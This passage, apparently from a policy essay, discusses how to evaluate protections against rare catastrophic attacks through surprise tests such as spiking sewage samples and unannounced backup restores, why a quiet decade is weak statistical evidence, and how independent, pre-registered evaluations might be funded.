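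Other protections need surprise tests. Researchers can add harmless genetic material to sewage samples and measure how long a laboratory takes to notice it. A hospital can ask its technicians to restore a computer from backups without advance notice. These tests are more informative than a checklist because the people responsible can't prepare for them.

Rare disasters are much harder to learn from. Suppose a set of protections halves the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without such an attack rises only from 82% to 90%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the protections worked. Funders will have to test individual protections, study near misses and accept that estimates of the combined effect remain partly a matter of judgement.

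Tests cost money too, and the results may embarrass whoever paid for them. If the OpenAI Foundation spent 5% of its $130 million on independent tests, the $6.5 million would fund several modest trials. Evaluators should publish their measure of success before a trial begins and report the results even if the programme fails. A company that sells the tool being tested should not choose the evaluator or control publication.
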